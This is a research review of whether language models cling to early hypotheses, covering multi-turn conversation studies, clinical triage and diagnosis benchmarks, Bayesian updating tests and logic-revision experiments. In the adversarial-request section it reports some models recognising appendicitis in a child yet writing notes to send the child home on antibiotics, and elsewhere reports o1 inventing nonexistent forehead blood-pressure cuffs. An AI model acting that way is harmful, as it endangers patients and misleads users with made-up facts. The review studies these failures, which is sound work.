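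*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests newer models on cases that unfold step by step. The researchers reordered the findings before a certain point in each case in up to four ways, leaving the later findings in place. This changed 29% to 53% of the final outcomes.

Much of this effect may come from models stopping too soon. They could submit a diagnosis before seeing all the findings, and Qwen3-8B usually did. When the other models reached the chosen point under both orders, they ended with different outcomes in only 6% to 21% of comparisons. They also assigned almost the same probabilities to the possible diagnoses at that point. The cases that reached it may have differed from the rest, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that order affects when a model submits a diagnosis as well as how it weighs the findings.

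The remaining disagreements are hard to interpret. If two diagnoses are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability can change which one the model gives, and a model that samples its answers may give different ones even when the order stays the same. The figures also don't show whether early or late findings gained influence, and only a gain for early findings would suggest lock-in.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reports an even larger effect. In 100 diagnostic cases, reversing a favourable order of findings lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 44.3%. The paper attributes the drop to how early the useful findings became available. If the score includes diagnoses made before all the findings were in, even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would score lower in the reversed order, because it would have only weak evidence for longer. A test for lock-in therefore has to compare the answers the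 model gives after it has seen all the findings.

### Information spread over several messages

Users often leave out details at first and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too soon may give three hours, which it then has to abandon.

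Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. When they got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

The models' best scores fell less than their average scores. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the score near the top of the range with the score near the bottom. The top score fell by 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled. The same model could therefore solve a problem in one run and fail in another, which fits the paper's explanation that models take a wrong turn and do not recover.

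Answering early seems to be one such wrong turn. On programming and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9 out of 100. Those that waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4, even though they had fewer chances to try again.

The models chose when to answer, so this comparison does not prove that answering early caused the failures. Each conversation also ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If Laban and colleagues measured timing against the actual length of each conversation, a correct first attempt would always count as late, exaggerating the gap between early and late answers.

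The later answers provide more direct evidence. They grew longer with each attempt, and even fully correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. Laban and colleagues think that models fill in missing details with assumptions, then fail to remove them when the user supplies the real ones. This resembles lock-in, although it involves parts of an answer more than a single hypothesis.

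Forgetting could produce similar failures. To test this, the researchers added a final message that repeated everything the user had said. The table gives average scores for two models on four of the tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages | Several messages, then everything repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

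Repeating the information recovered about half of the loss, so the models had probably failed to use some of it. But they still scored 14 to 18 points below their results with a single message, even though the last message contained everything they needed. Something in the earlier conversation was still lowering their scores, most likely their own wrong answers.

The loss also appears in other models and tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports drops of 14 to 22 points in five models, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to questions that require several facts, with or without a search system to supply them. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real series of patient questions. GPT-5's score there fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 two turns later, but follow-up questions may be harder, so those figures don't isolate the effect of the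 earlier conversation.

A model can give too much weight to the latest message as well as to its starting point. In one of Laban and colleagues' tasks, the user supplied new documents at each turn and the model updated a summary. By the eighth turn, 20% of its citations were to the newest documents and only 8% were to those from the second or third turn. The model also cited documents from the first turn more than those from the middle turns.

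Researchers could separate reliance on earlier answers from these other effects by keeping every user message the same and changing only the model's replies. If a wrong early answer lowers the final score more than a neutral reply of the same length does, the wrong answer itself causes the additional drop.

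## Do models hold on to a first diagnosis as clinicians do?

When language models work through a medical case in stages, a wrong first diagnosis usually stays wrong, and the opening symptoms can strongly affect which disease they name. Clinicians make similar errors. But few experiments show that models keep a diagnosis because they gave it first. In a large triage study, for instance, the models' final accuracy hardly depended on whether the main symptom came first or last.

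### Triage during a conversation

Triage nurses decide how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs care. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models can do this while the nurse and patient are still talking. The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

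Language models generated 425 conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each conversation opened with four turns about the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. The researchers asked six models for an urgency level after those four turns, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. For comparison, they gave the models the complete hospital record.

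They scored agreement with the correct level using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the results for the generated conversations.

| Model | Complete record | After four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
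| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

When given the rest of the conversation, the two Qwen models scored reliably worse and the other four showed no reliable change. Scores were higher on the clinician-written conversations, at 0.42 to 0.64 after four turns and 0.48 to 0.63 at the end, with no reliable change between the two points. The models mostly chose level 2 or 3, and on the generated conversations their answers agreed with each other far more than with the correct answers.

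Three clinicians then read 50 of the generated conversations in the same stages. At each stage they could choose a level or wait for more information. They tended to wait until the later stages, and scored 0.93, 0.94 and 0.89. Given the same choice, the models most often committed after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, and the best scored 0.295.

The clinicians waited longer before answering, but that explains at most part of the gap. When the models had to answer at every stage, their scores did not rise as they saw more of the records, so waiting longer would probably not have helped them. Even with the complete records, no model scored above 0.70. The clinicians were also much better at judging urgency from what they read.

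### Attachment to a first answer, or reliance on one cue?

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. When they deleted the four opening turns, agreement at the first checkpoint fell by 0.03 to 0.21. Deleting later turns usually made little difference.

However, the effect of the opening shrank as the conversation went on. By the end, models that were never given those four turns scored only 0.01 to 0.09 below their usual result. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, every model's final score was within about 0.03 of normal. Shuffling the whole conversation changed final scores by no more than that.

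This is evidence against lock-in, because lock-in should make the final scores depend on the order. Each checkpoint was also a fresh prompt without the model's earlier answers, so those answers could not influence later ones. The results fit better with the models relying on one cue, wherever it appears. The models could often work out the chief complaint from the later turns, which may be why deleting it lowered the scores so little. These scores summarize hundreds of cases, though, so some individual answers could have changed without affecting the total.

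The later turns did influence the models. In the generated conversations, for four open models, the probability of giving the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six between the first checkpoint and the last. The models may have assigned more probability to a wrong first answer, which would look like lock-in, or they may have misread the new information. Tracking the probability of the first answer as well would help distinguish these explanations.

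The main tests ran with the models' reasoning modes off. Turning reasoning on did not remove the plateau, and it lowered most models' scores. Claude's final score, for example, fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

### Two diseases, one opening

Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that the opening matters. In their benchmark, *CLIMB*, a model interviews a simulated patient who may have several diseases at once. For one experiment, they created 195 patients, each with two equally severe diseases, and the model interviewed each patient twice. One interview opened with three findings that pointed to the first disease and the other with three that pointed to the second, while everything else about the patient stayed the same.

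GPT-5.6 named the disease behind the opening findings in 65% of interviews and the other disease in 32%. For Gemma-4, the figures were 58% and 41%. The opening findings came from each disease in turn, so the gap cannot be due to one disease being easier to recognize. GPT-5.6 named both diseases in only 17% of interviews, although it was instructed not to stop at one likely diagnosis.

This is closer to premature closure than to lock-in. Both diseases were present, so evidence for the second gave the model no reason to drop the first. The opening also gave three findings for one disease, while the model had to ask about the other.

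The models' questions made the imbalance worse. In a separate set of interviews by four open models, Kesmen and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model read each transcript as it developed and list the diagnoses that the transcript supported. The opening disease initially led an equally severe one by 8 percentage points. The lead was 16 points when the interviewer stopped, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 29. The fresh copy did not know what the interviewer suspected, so Kesmen and colleagues attribute the growing lead to the interviewer's choice of questions.

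Asking more questions did not fix this. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. It also did poorly when given the complete record. In a test with pairs of respiratory diseases, it named exactly the right pair in 26% of cases, while a simple statistical classifier trained on similar cases did so in 79%.

Kesmen and colleagues compare the models to a "single-hypothesis tracker", an idealized doctor who follows one working diagnosis and asks only about that. In their formal version, the doctor's support for all the diagnoses has to add up to 1, so a second disease can gain support only if the first loses some. If one disease has 0.9, another can have at most 0.1, even when the patient clearly has both.

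The comparison with clinicians is useful, but it does not fit everything the models did. They often named too many diseases, averaging about two for patients who had only one. They could also identify a second disease when the opening symptoms were consistent with it. GPT-5.6 named the second disease in 51% of interviews that opened with two symptoms shared by both diseases, compared with 37% when the two opening symptoms belonged only to the first.

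### Answering when the information is missing

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use the clinical term "premature closure" for a different failure. They apply it when a model answers but should abstain, ask for more information, refuse or send the patient for urgent care, whether or not it has considered the alternatives.

They first removed the correct option from half of a set of medical exam questions and told the models they could abstain. The questions came from MedQA, based on US licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, from African medical schools. They also used 861 health questions from the HealthBench benchmark and 191 requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately, before and after the researchers added a safety instruction.

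| Model | MedQA, no right option | AfriMed-QA, no right option | Adversarial requests | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% | 74% → 54% | 21% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% | 59% → 51% | 25% → 19% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% | 90% → 76% | 24% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 77% → 62% | 34% → 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% | 91% → 82% | 45% → 38% |

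For the exam questions, the safety instruction was to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the other questions, it was to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to admit lacking the information for specific advice. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but answered fewer of the intact ones correctly. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions.

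Models did worst on health questions that lacked important details but seemed harmless, such as one about recurrent hand tremors. They answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for the missing details. When a vague question contained signs of an emergency, they failed to respond with enough urgency only 5% to 36% of the time. The open-ended figures rely on judgments by GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, although a second judge mostly agreed with it.

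None of this shows that a model is holding on to a first hypothesis. A model that picks the least bad of four wrong options may have considered all of them carefully. In one adversarial request, a child had clear signs of appendicitis and the user asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis but still went along with this dangerous plan and wrote the notes.

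### Familiar patterns that mislead

A model can also go wrong because a case resembles one it has seen many times in training. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual solution stops someone from finding a better one. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke this effect. In one, a patient is taking a blood thinner, which usually suggests a risk of bleeding in the brain. The question also states that the patient has no brain, which makes such a bleed impossible, but GPT-4o still considered it a possibility.

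Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and OpenAI's o1 got 48%. The newest of these models came out in early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The physicians were sometimes misled too. Of the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine correctly.

The questions required only basic medical knowledge, so that errors would reveal inflexible thinking. Some errors may still have come from false information. On one question, o1 recommended rechecking a patient's blood pressure and claimed that special cuffs could measure it on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet confirmed that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

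Even if they do, this is a different problem from lock-in. The model learns the misleading habit in training, before it sees anything about the patient, and the question includes the contrary fact from the start. Such habits could produce poor first hypotheses, but the test does not show whether a model would keep one as new evidence arrived.

### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

Sometimes the first hypothesis comes from the patient. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) studied this by turning 1,273 exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. The patient described the case neutrally in one version, and in the other believed a plausible wrong answer and kept emphasizing whatever supported it, although the contrary facts remained in the conversation. After three rounds, the model chose one of four answers.

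| Model | Neutral patient | Insistent patient | Insistent patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |

Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected by chance, but they chose the most misleading of the three wrong answers as that belief. Models would probably have picked it in more than a third of their errors even without the patient's suggestion. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the patient influenced them.

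Telling models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised their accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Telling them to separate facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six models worse.

In the proposed remedy, one model talks to the patient and a second, o1-mini, reads the conversation and decides. This helped every model except GPT-4o (last column). But when o1-mini handled the whole consultation, it scored 87.2% with neutral patients and 85.1% with insistent ones. It did better alone than with any other model's interview, so most of the gain probably came from using a stronger model to decide. Researchers could test whether separating the two jobs helps by giving the decision to a second copy of the interviewing model.

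These models are now old, and the patient insisted more strongly than most patients would. The experiment also measures deference to somebody else's hypothesis, as when triage notes led Veterans Affairs doctors to test less for embolism. A model that defers to a patient may be too quick to abandon its own first impression.

### How far does the likeness to clinicians go?

The main evidence that models hold on to a first diagnosis much as clinicians do comes from Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They had 32 models work through 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds, requesting test results as they went. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models show the same biases as novice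 clinicians, including anchoring and premature closure.

The figures are less clear than that conclusion. Braitsch and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but the rates were 66% for wrong diagnoses and 49% for right ones. Many right diagnoses counted as lost only because the last round required a precise subtype of the cancer. That requirement could also make a model seem stuck on a first diagnosis that it had improved. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

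*From Hindsight to Foresight* found even more persistence over six steps in 181 cases. When a new fact arrived after a wrong diagnosis, the next diagnosis was also wrong in 272 of 330 instances. But in over half of the cases, the diagnosis was wrong at every step, which could reflect missing knowledge or weak evidence. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) points out that some diagnoses deserve to be kept, so counting how often they persist is not enough to establish lock-in, in models or in doctors.

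Other results are evidence against early closure. In *VeriDx* (2026), models that received cases in stages often listed too many possible diagnoses and then failed to narrow the list. The models in CLIMB also added diseases the patient did not have.

Models share some of clinicians' errors, but nobody has shown that the causes are the same. Knowledge of the diseases protected the Dutch residents against a misleading early cue. Braitsch and colleagues argue that knowledge is not the main problem for models, because those that requested more of the available results were more accurate. But stronger models may simply be better at both requesting results and diagnosing, and GPT-5.6 missed diseases even when it had the complete record. Braitsch and colleagues also suggest that models overlook facts in the middle of long transcripts and have learned mostly from cases written up in full. Neither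 explanation applies easily to doctors, who learn much of their work from patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

Of these experiments, only the triage study gave clinicians and models the same unfolding cases. The clinicians started from the same chief complaints but waited for more information and almost always reached the right level of urgency.

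## Do models revise a conclusion when contrary evidence arrives?

Models usually move their estimates in the right direction when new evidence contradicts them, but often by the wrong amount. In some tests their estimates barely change, and in others the models treat irrelevant details as important. In one experiment, hiding a model's earlier answer from it more than doubled how often it changed its answer.

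A model is sometimes right to keep its first diagnosis, so several groups have controlled the new evidence or compared models' revisions with those of doctors or an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

### Moving too little and moving too much

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and a new finding is four times as likely under the alternative as under the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule the odds become even, so the probability should fall to 0.50. A model that stops at 0.70 has revised too little, while one that drops to 0.20 has revised too much, because it has treated the finding as 16 times as likely under the alternative.

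Revising too much is the opposite of lock-in. A model that revises too little may be locked in or just cautious in general, so researchers need to compare its response to contrary evidence with its response to supporting evidence of the same strength.

Tests of whether models revise their conclusions need neutral information as a control. Some models might lower their confidence whenever a new message arrives, whatever it contains. In a test with only contrary evidence, such a model would seem to revise well. A neutral finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the model's confidence. If confidence falls, part of the model's response to contrary evidence is probably a reaction to receiving a new message rather than to its content.

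### The script concordance test

Medical schools already have a test of how people weigh new findings. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to write and score one. Each question names a hypothesis, adds a finding and asks what the finding does to the hypothesis. An invented question in this format would be:

- **Case:** A woman became short of breath two days after a long flight.
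- **If you were thinking of:** pulmonary embolism
- **And then you were to find:** a CT scan that shows no clot in the arteries of her lungs
- **This hypothesis would become:** −2 (very unlikely), −1 (unlikely), 0 (neither likely nor unlikely), +1 (more likely) or +2 (very likely)

There is no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and each answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Fournier and colleagues give an example with 18 panel members:

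| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members who chose it | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The final score is the average credit across all questions, as a percentage. The panel members would average only 85% on this question, so doctors' scores are a better benchmark for a model than 100%.

An answer of 0 means the finding makes no difference, not that the test-taker is unsure. Fournier and colleagues note that novices find it hard to call a finding irrelevant because this takes experience. Questions whose best answer is 0 therefore act as a neutral control.

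The test has two limitations as a measure of lock-in. First, the question supplies the hypothesis and test-takers must treat each finding separately, so they have no hypothesis of their own to defend. Second, the scale's labels don't distinguish how much a finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis from how likely the diagnosis is afterwards. Someone might choose "very likely" because the diagnosis was already likely, even though the new finding added little.

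### Models against students and doctors

McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI. The questions came from ten sets that 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) had also taken. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports these scores:

| Model | Score |
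|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the question sets but performed below senior residents and attending physicians. They also chose extreme ratings too often, especially the models trained to reason. The models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, The Gateway's news report on the study. Both faults suggest that the models revise too much. A model that overrates every finding may appear either locked in or too quick to revise, depending on whether the latest finding supports its current conclusion.

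GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview was surprising because o1-preview is a reasoning model and usually did better on medical tests. The same reversal appears in an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, where GPT-4o scored 63.6% and o1-preview 58.5%. One possible explanation is that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to build up arguments for one view and then hold to it. But o3 is also a reasoning model and had the highest score, so reasoning does not always lower scores.

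In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for newer models. They revealed the findings from 194 real emergency cases in stages. At each stage, the model rated how the new finding affected each possible diagnosis on the list, then ranked the diagnoses. Two emergency physicians did the same, and a third settled their disagreements.

Thinking mode did not help. The table shows how well two models agreed with the physicians' ratings, measured by weighted kappa, as in the triage study, and how well their rankings correlated with the physicians'. On both measures, 1 is a perfect match.

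| Model | Ratings, thinking off | Ratings, thinking on | Rankings, thinking off | Rankings, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.646 | 0.638 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.591 |

Only the drop in Claude's rankings was statistically significant. Claude also gave far more nonzero ratings with thinking on (737, versus 418 with it off), while GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer (323 versus 354). Thinking may lead one model to rate more findings as significant without having that effect on another.

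The physicians' disagreements limit how closely a model can be expected to match them. The first two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. But their final rankings had a correlation of 0.766 with each other, while the best model's final rankings had a correlation of only 0.634 with the physicians' consensus.

Mehandru and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy fell as findings accumulated. They suggest that early mistakes in the ranking carried over into later stages, which would be a form of lock-in. However, seven of the eight models chose the right diagnosis more often when they went through the findings in stages than when they got them all at once (69.6% versus 61.3% for GPT-5.2). The prompts differed in other ways, so this does not prove that working in stages helps. Still, if early rankings strongly influenced later ones, accuracy should have been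 lower when the models worked in stages.

The models improved greatly when they received a physician's explanation of each finding. Mehandru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had the medical knowledge but struggled to apply it. But the explanations sometimes gave the answer away, as when one stated that pulmonary embolism was the least likely diagnosis.

### A patient who gets better or worse

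*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, a study by Zeng and Zhang, includes both controls that such a test needs. It used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At several points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next day.

In the main experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the model's previous assessment fixed and invented the next set of measurements, making the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen and need for extra oxygen better or worse by three amounts. The model was Qwen3-8B with its visible reasoning turned off. The last two columns show the average change in the model's estimate, in percentage points.

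| Strength of evidence | Breathing rate, per minute | Oxygen saturation, points | Oxygen flow, litres per minute | Patient worse | Patient better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | +16.43 | −11.66 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | +30.86 | −18.72 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | +45.21 | −25.55 |

The model's estimate rose in at least 97% of cases when the patient got worse and fell in at least 87% when the patient got better. Stronger evidence nearly always produced a larger change. The estimate did not change when the model learned only that there were no new measurements, and repeating the old measurements shifted it by an average of 0.74 points. The model was therefore responding to the content of the evidence rather than just to receiving a message.

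It responded more to bad news than to good news, however. Some of this gap arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. Zeng and Zhang corrected for this by dividing each change by the room available:

asymmetry = rise / (100 − previous estimate) − fall / previous estimate

If the previous estimate was 40%, a rise of 30 points and a fall of 20 points would each use half of the available room, so the asymmetry would be zero. The average asymmetry was −0.03 for subtle evidence, 0.06 for moderate evidence and 0.16 for strong evidence. After the correction, the model still overreacted to bad news relative to good news when the evidence was moderate or strong.

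This correction does not match Bayes' rule. For a patient whose risk is 20%, evidence of 4 to 1 should raise the risk to 50% or lower it to about 6%, depending on its direction, which gives an asymmetry of −0.33. Among the patients with the lowest previous estimates, the model's asymmetry under strong evidence was +0.32, so it seems to have lowered its estimates far too little when the evidence pointed to lower risk.

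But the good and bad news may not have been equally strong. The measurements had to stay within realistic limits, and a patient with an oxygen saturation of 97% can lose seven points but gain only three. Patients with low estimates probably had the least room to improve. This could explain why the asymmetry was largest for them and grew with the size of the change.

Even a real preference for bad news would not be lock-in, because it doesn't depend on which hypothesis the model favoured first. A model with this preference would be slow to lower a high estimate but quick to raise a low one.

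### Why Zeng and Zhang call the updating unreliable

In another experiment, which comes closer to lock-in, Zeng and Zhang kept all the patient's measurements the same and changed only the number presented to the model as its own previous estimate. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. In a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24 percentage points.

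The previous estimate should have had little influence because it could add almost no information. The model's summary of the patient covered the preceding 24 hours, which included everything since admission. The model had no way to detect that the estimate was invented, but even a real one would have been based mostly on data already in the summary.

Zeng and Zhang also compared estimates that the model made with and without its real previous assessment. Including the assessment made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. It increased the average error of each of the eight models they tested by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

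That part of the evidence is weaker because the main model was bad at the task. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and what happened, was 0.281 without the previous assessment and 0.284 with it. A model that answered 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. When estimates are this poor, a change in their accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model weighed the evidence properly, but the experiment with the invented number doesn't have this problem.

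Warning the model that its previous assessment might be wrong or out of date reduced the pull towards that assessment by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. Zeng and Zhang then tried a simple rule that used the assessment only when several measurements had moved in the same direction as the change it caused. The assessment's influence then did slightly more good than harm, but the rule allowed it in fewer than 6% of cases.

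### Logic problems with one changed fact

In medicine, researchers have to estimate how much a finding should count, but in logic problems the rules determine the right answer both before and after a premise changes. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain, then changed one premise and asked again.

Suppose the premises are that every bird in an aviary can fly and that Pip is a bird in that aviary. It follows that Pip can fly. If the second premise is removed, the answer should change to "uncertain". Adding that the aviary has a green roof should not change the answer, so irrelevant additions like this serve as the neutral control.

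Dhanda measured under-revision as inertia, the share of cases where the model started with the right answer and kept it after it had become wrong. Over-flip is the opposite error, in which the model drops a right answer because of an irrelevant fact.

| Model | Cases | Right before the change | Right after the change | Inertia | Over-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
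| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% |

The two larger Qwen models mostly kept outdated answers. Qwen3-1.7B always revised correctly when a new premise supported the conclusion, but never when a premise was removed or a new fact defeated the conclusion. The smallest model answered "uncertain" to every changed problem, so its over-flip score of zero is not evidence that it can recognize irrelevant facts.

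The models are small, the cases are very few, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The changed problems may also have been inherently harder for them. Dhanda does not report how the models did on the changed premises without first answering the original question. Without that comparison, inertia could reflect poor logic rather than attachment to the first answer.

*DERELAB*, by Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, is a much larger test, with 900 conversations and more recent models. It uses invented words such as "Kitylu" so that models cannot rely on memorized facts. Some conversations involve general rules with exceptions, and others involve a hierarchy in which each group inherits properties from the one above it. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" after each new fact.

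The measure of bias looks only at turns where the model had just answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports "yes" − accuracy when it defeats "yes"

| Model | Gap, rules with exceptions | Gap, hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
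| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.01 | 0.31 |

Across all models, 17 of the 19 comparisons that Sadhu and colleagues could test showed a statistically significant bias against facts that defeated the model's answer. The size of the bias varied widely. In the conversations about rules, GPT-5.1 revised correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts, while Qwen3-32B with thinking on had a gap of less than one percentage point, which was still statistically significant.

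Gemma-4-MoE seemed to have no bias on rules with exceptions, but this depended on the order of the questions. Its gap rose from −0.01 to 0.26 when it had to judge the new fact's effect before saying whether the conclusion still held.

Thinking mode nearly eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B, which is the best evidence here that written reasoning can help a model revise. But that result comes from one model, and GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.67 even though it is a reasoning model. GPT-5-mini correctly identified a defeating fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time.

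That combination looks like lock-in, since the model recognized the contrary evidence and kept its answer anyway. But the model may have answered "yes" because a weakened conclusion can still be likely in everyday reasoning, even though the formal rules required withdrawing it. The bias gap could also reflect a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than a tendency to keep the previous answer. Comparing these turns with ones where the answer should change from "no" to "yes" would help distinguish the two tendencies.

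Models that failed to revise at one turn sometimes revised later. When the right answer changed in conversations about rules, GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer 43% of the time, and Qwen3-32B without thinking did so 48% of the time. GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer only 2% of the time, despite its large bias gap.

### Attachment to an answer and sensitivity to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that the same models revised their answers too little in some cases and too much in others. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed it advice attributed to another model and let it answer again. The researchers made up the advice, so they could control what it recommended and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

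They also varied whether the advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it or was blank, and whether the model could see that answer in the conversation or saw "xx" in its place. The second comparison would be impossible with human participants, because people remember what they have just said.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible, the model never changed it after supporting or blank advice, which is sensible because neither counted against the answer. When the first answer was hidden, some changes were random variation, because the model sampled a new answer each time.

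The clearer fault was that seeing its own answer made the model more confident in it, although the answer contained no new evidence about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. The bias fits the definition of lock-in well, but the model may partly be repeating text in its context, as Garcia's small models did with a wrong final line.

The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Showing this takes some care, because even an ideal reasoner reacts more to opposition in many cases. If the model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule gives:

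odds after the advice = 3 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.29

If a model gives its answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.75, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.56, a fall of 19 percentage points. If the same adviser agrees, the probability rises to 0.88, an increase of only about 13 points. Kumaran and colleagues therefore divided each actual change by the change that Bayes' rule required, and found that the model overreacted to opposition much more than to agreement.

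When the model can see its first answer, the two biases have opposite effects. The researchers estimated the boost from seeing the answer in trials with blank advice and subtracted it before calculating the overreaction. This assumes that the boost is equally large when the advice contradicts the answer, which may not be true. The comparison with the answer hidden does not need that assumption.

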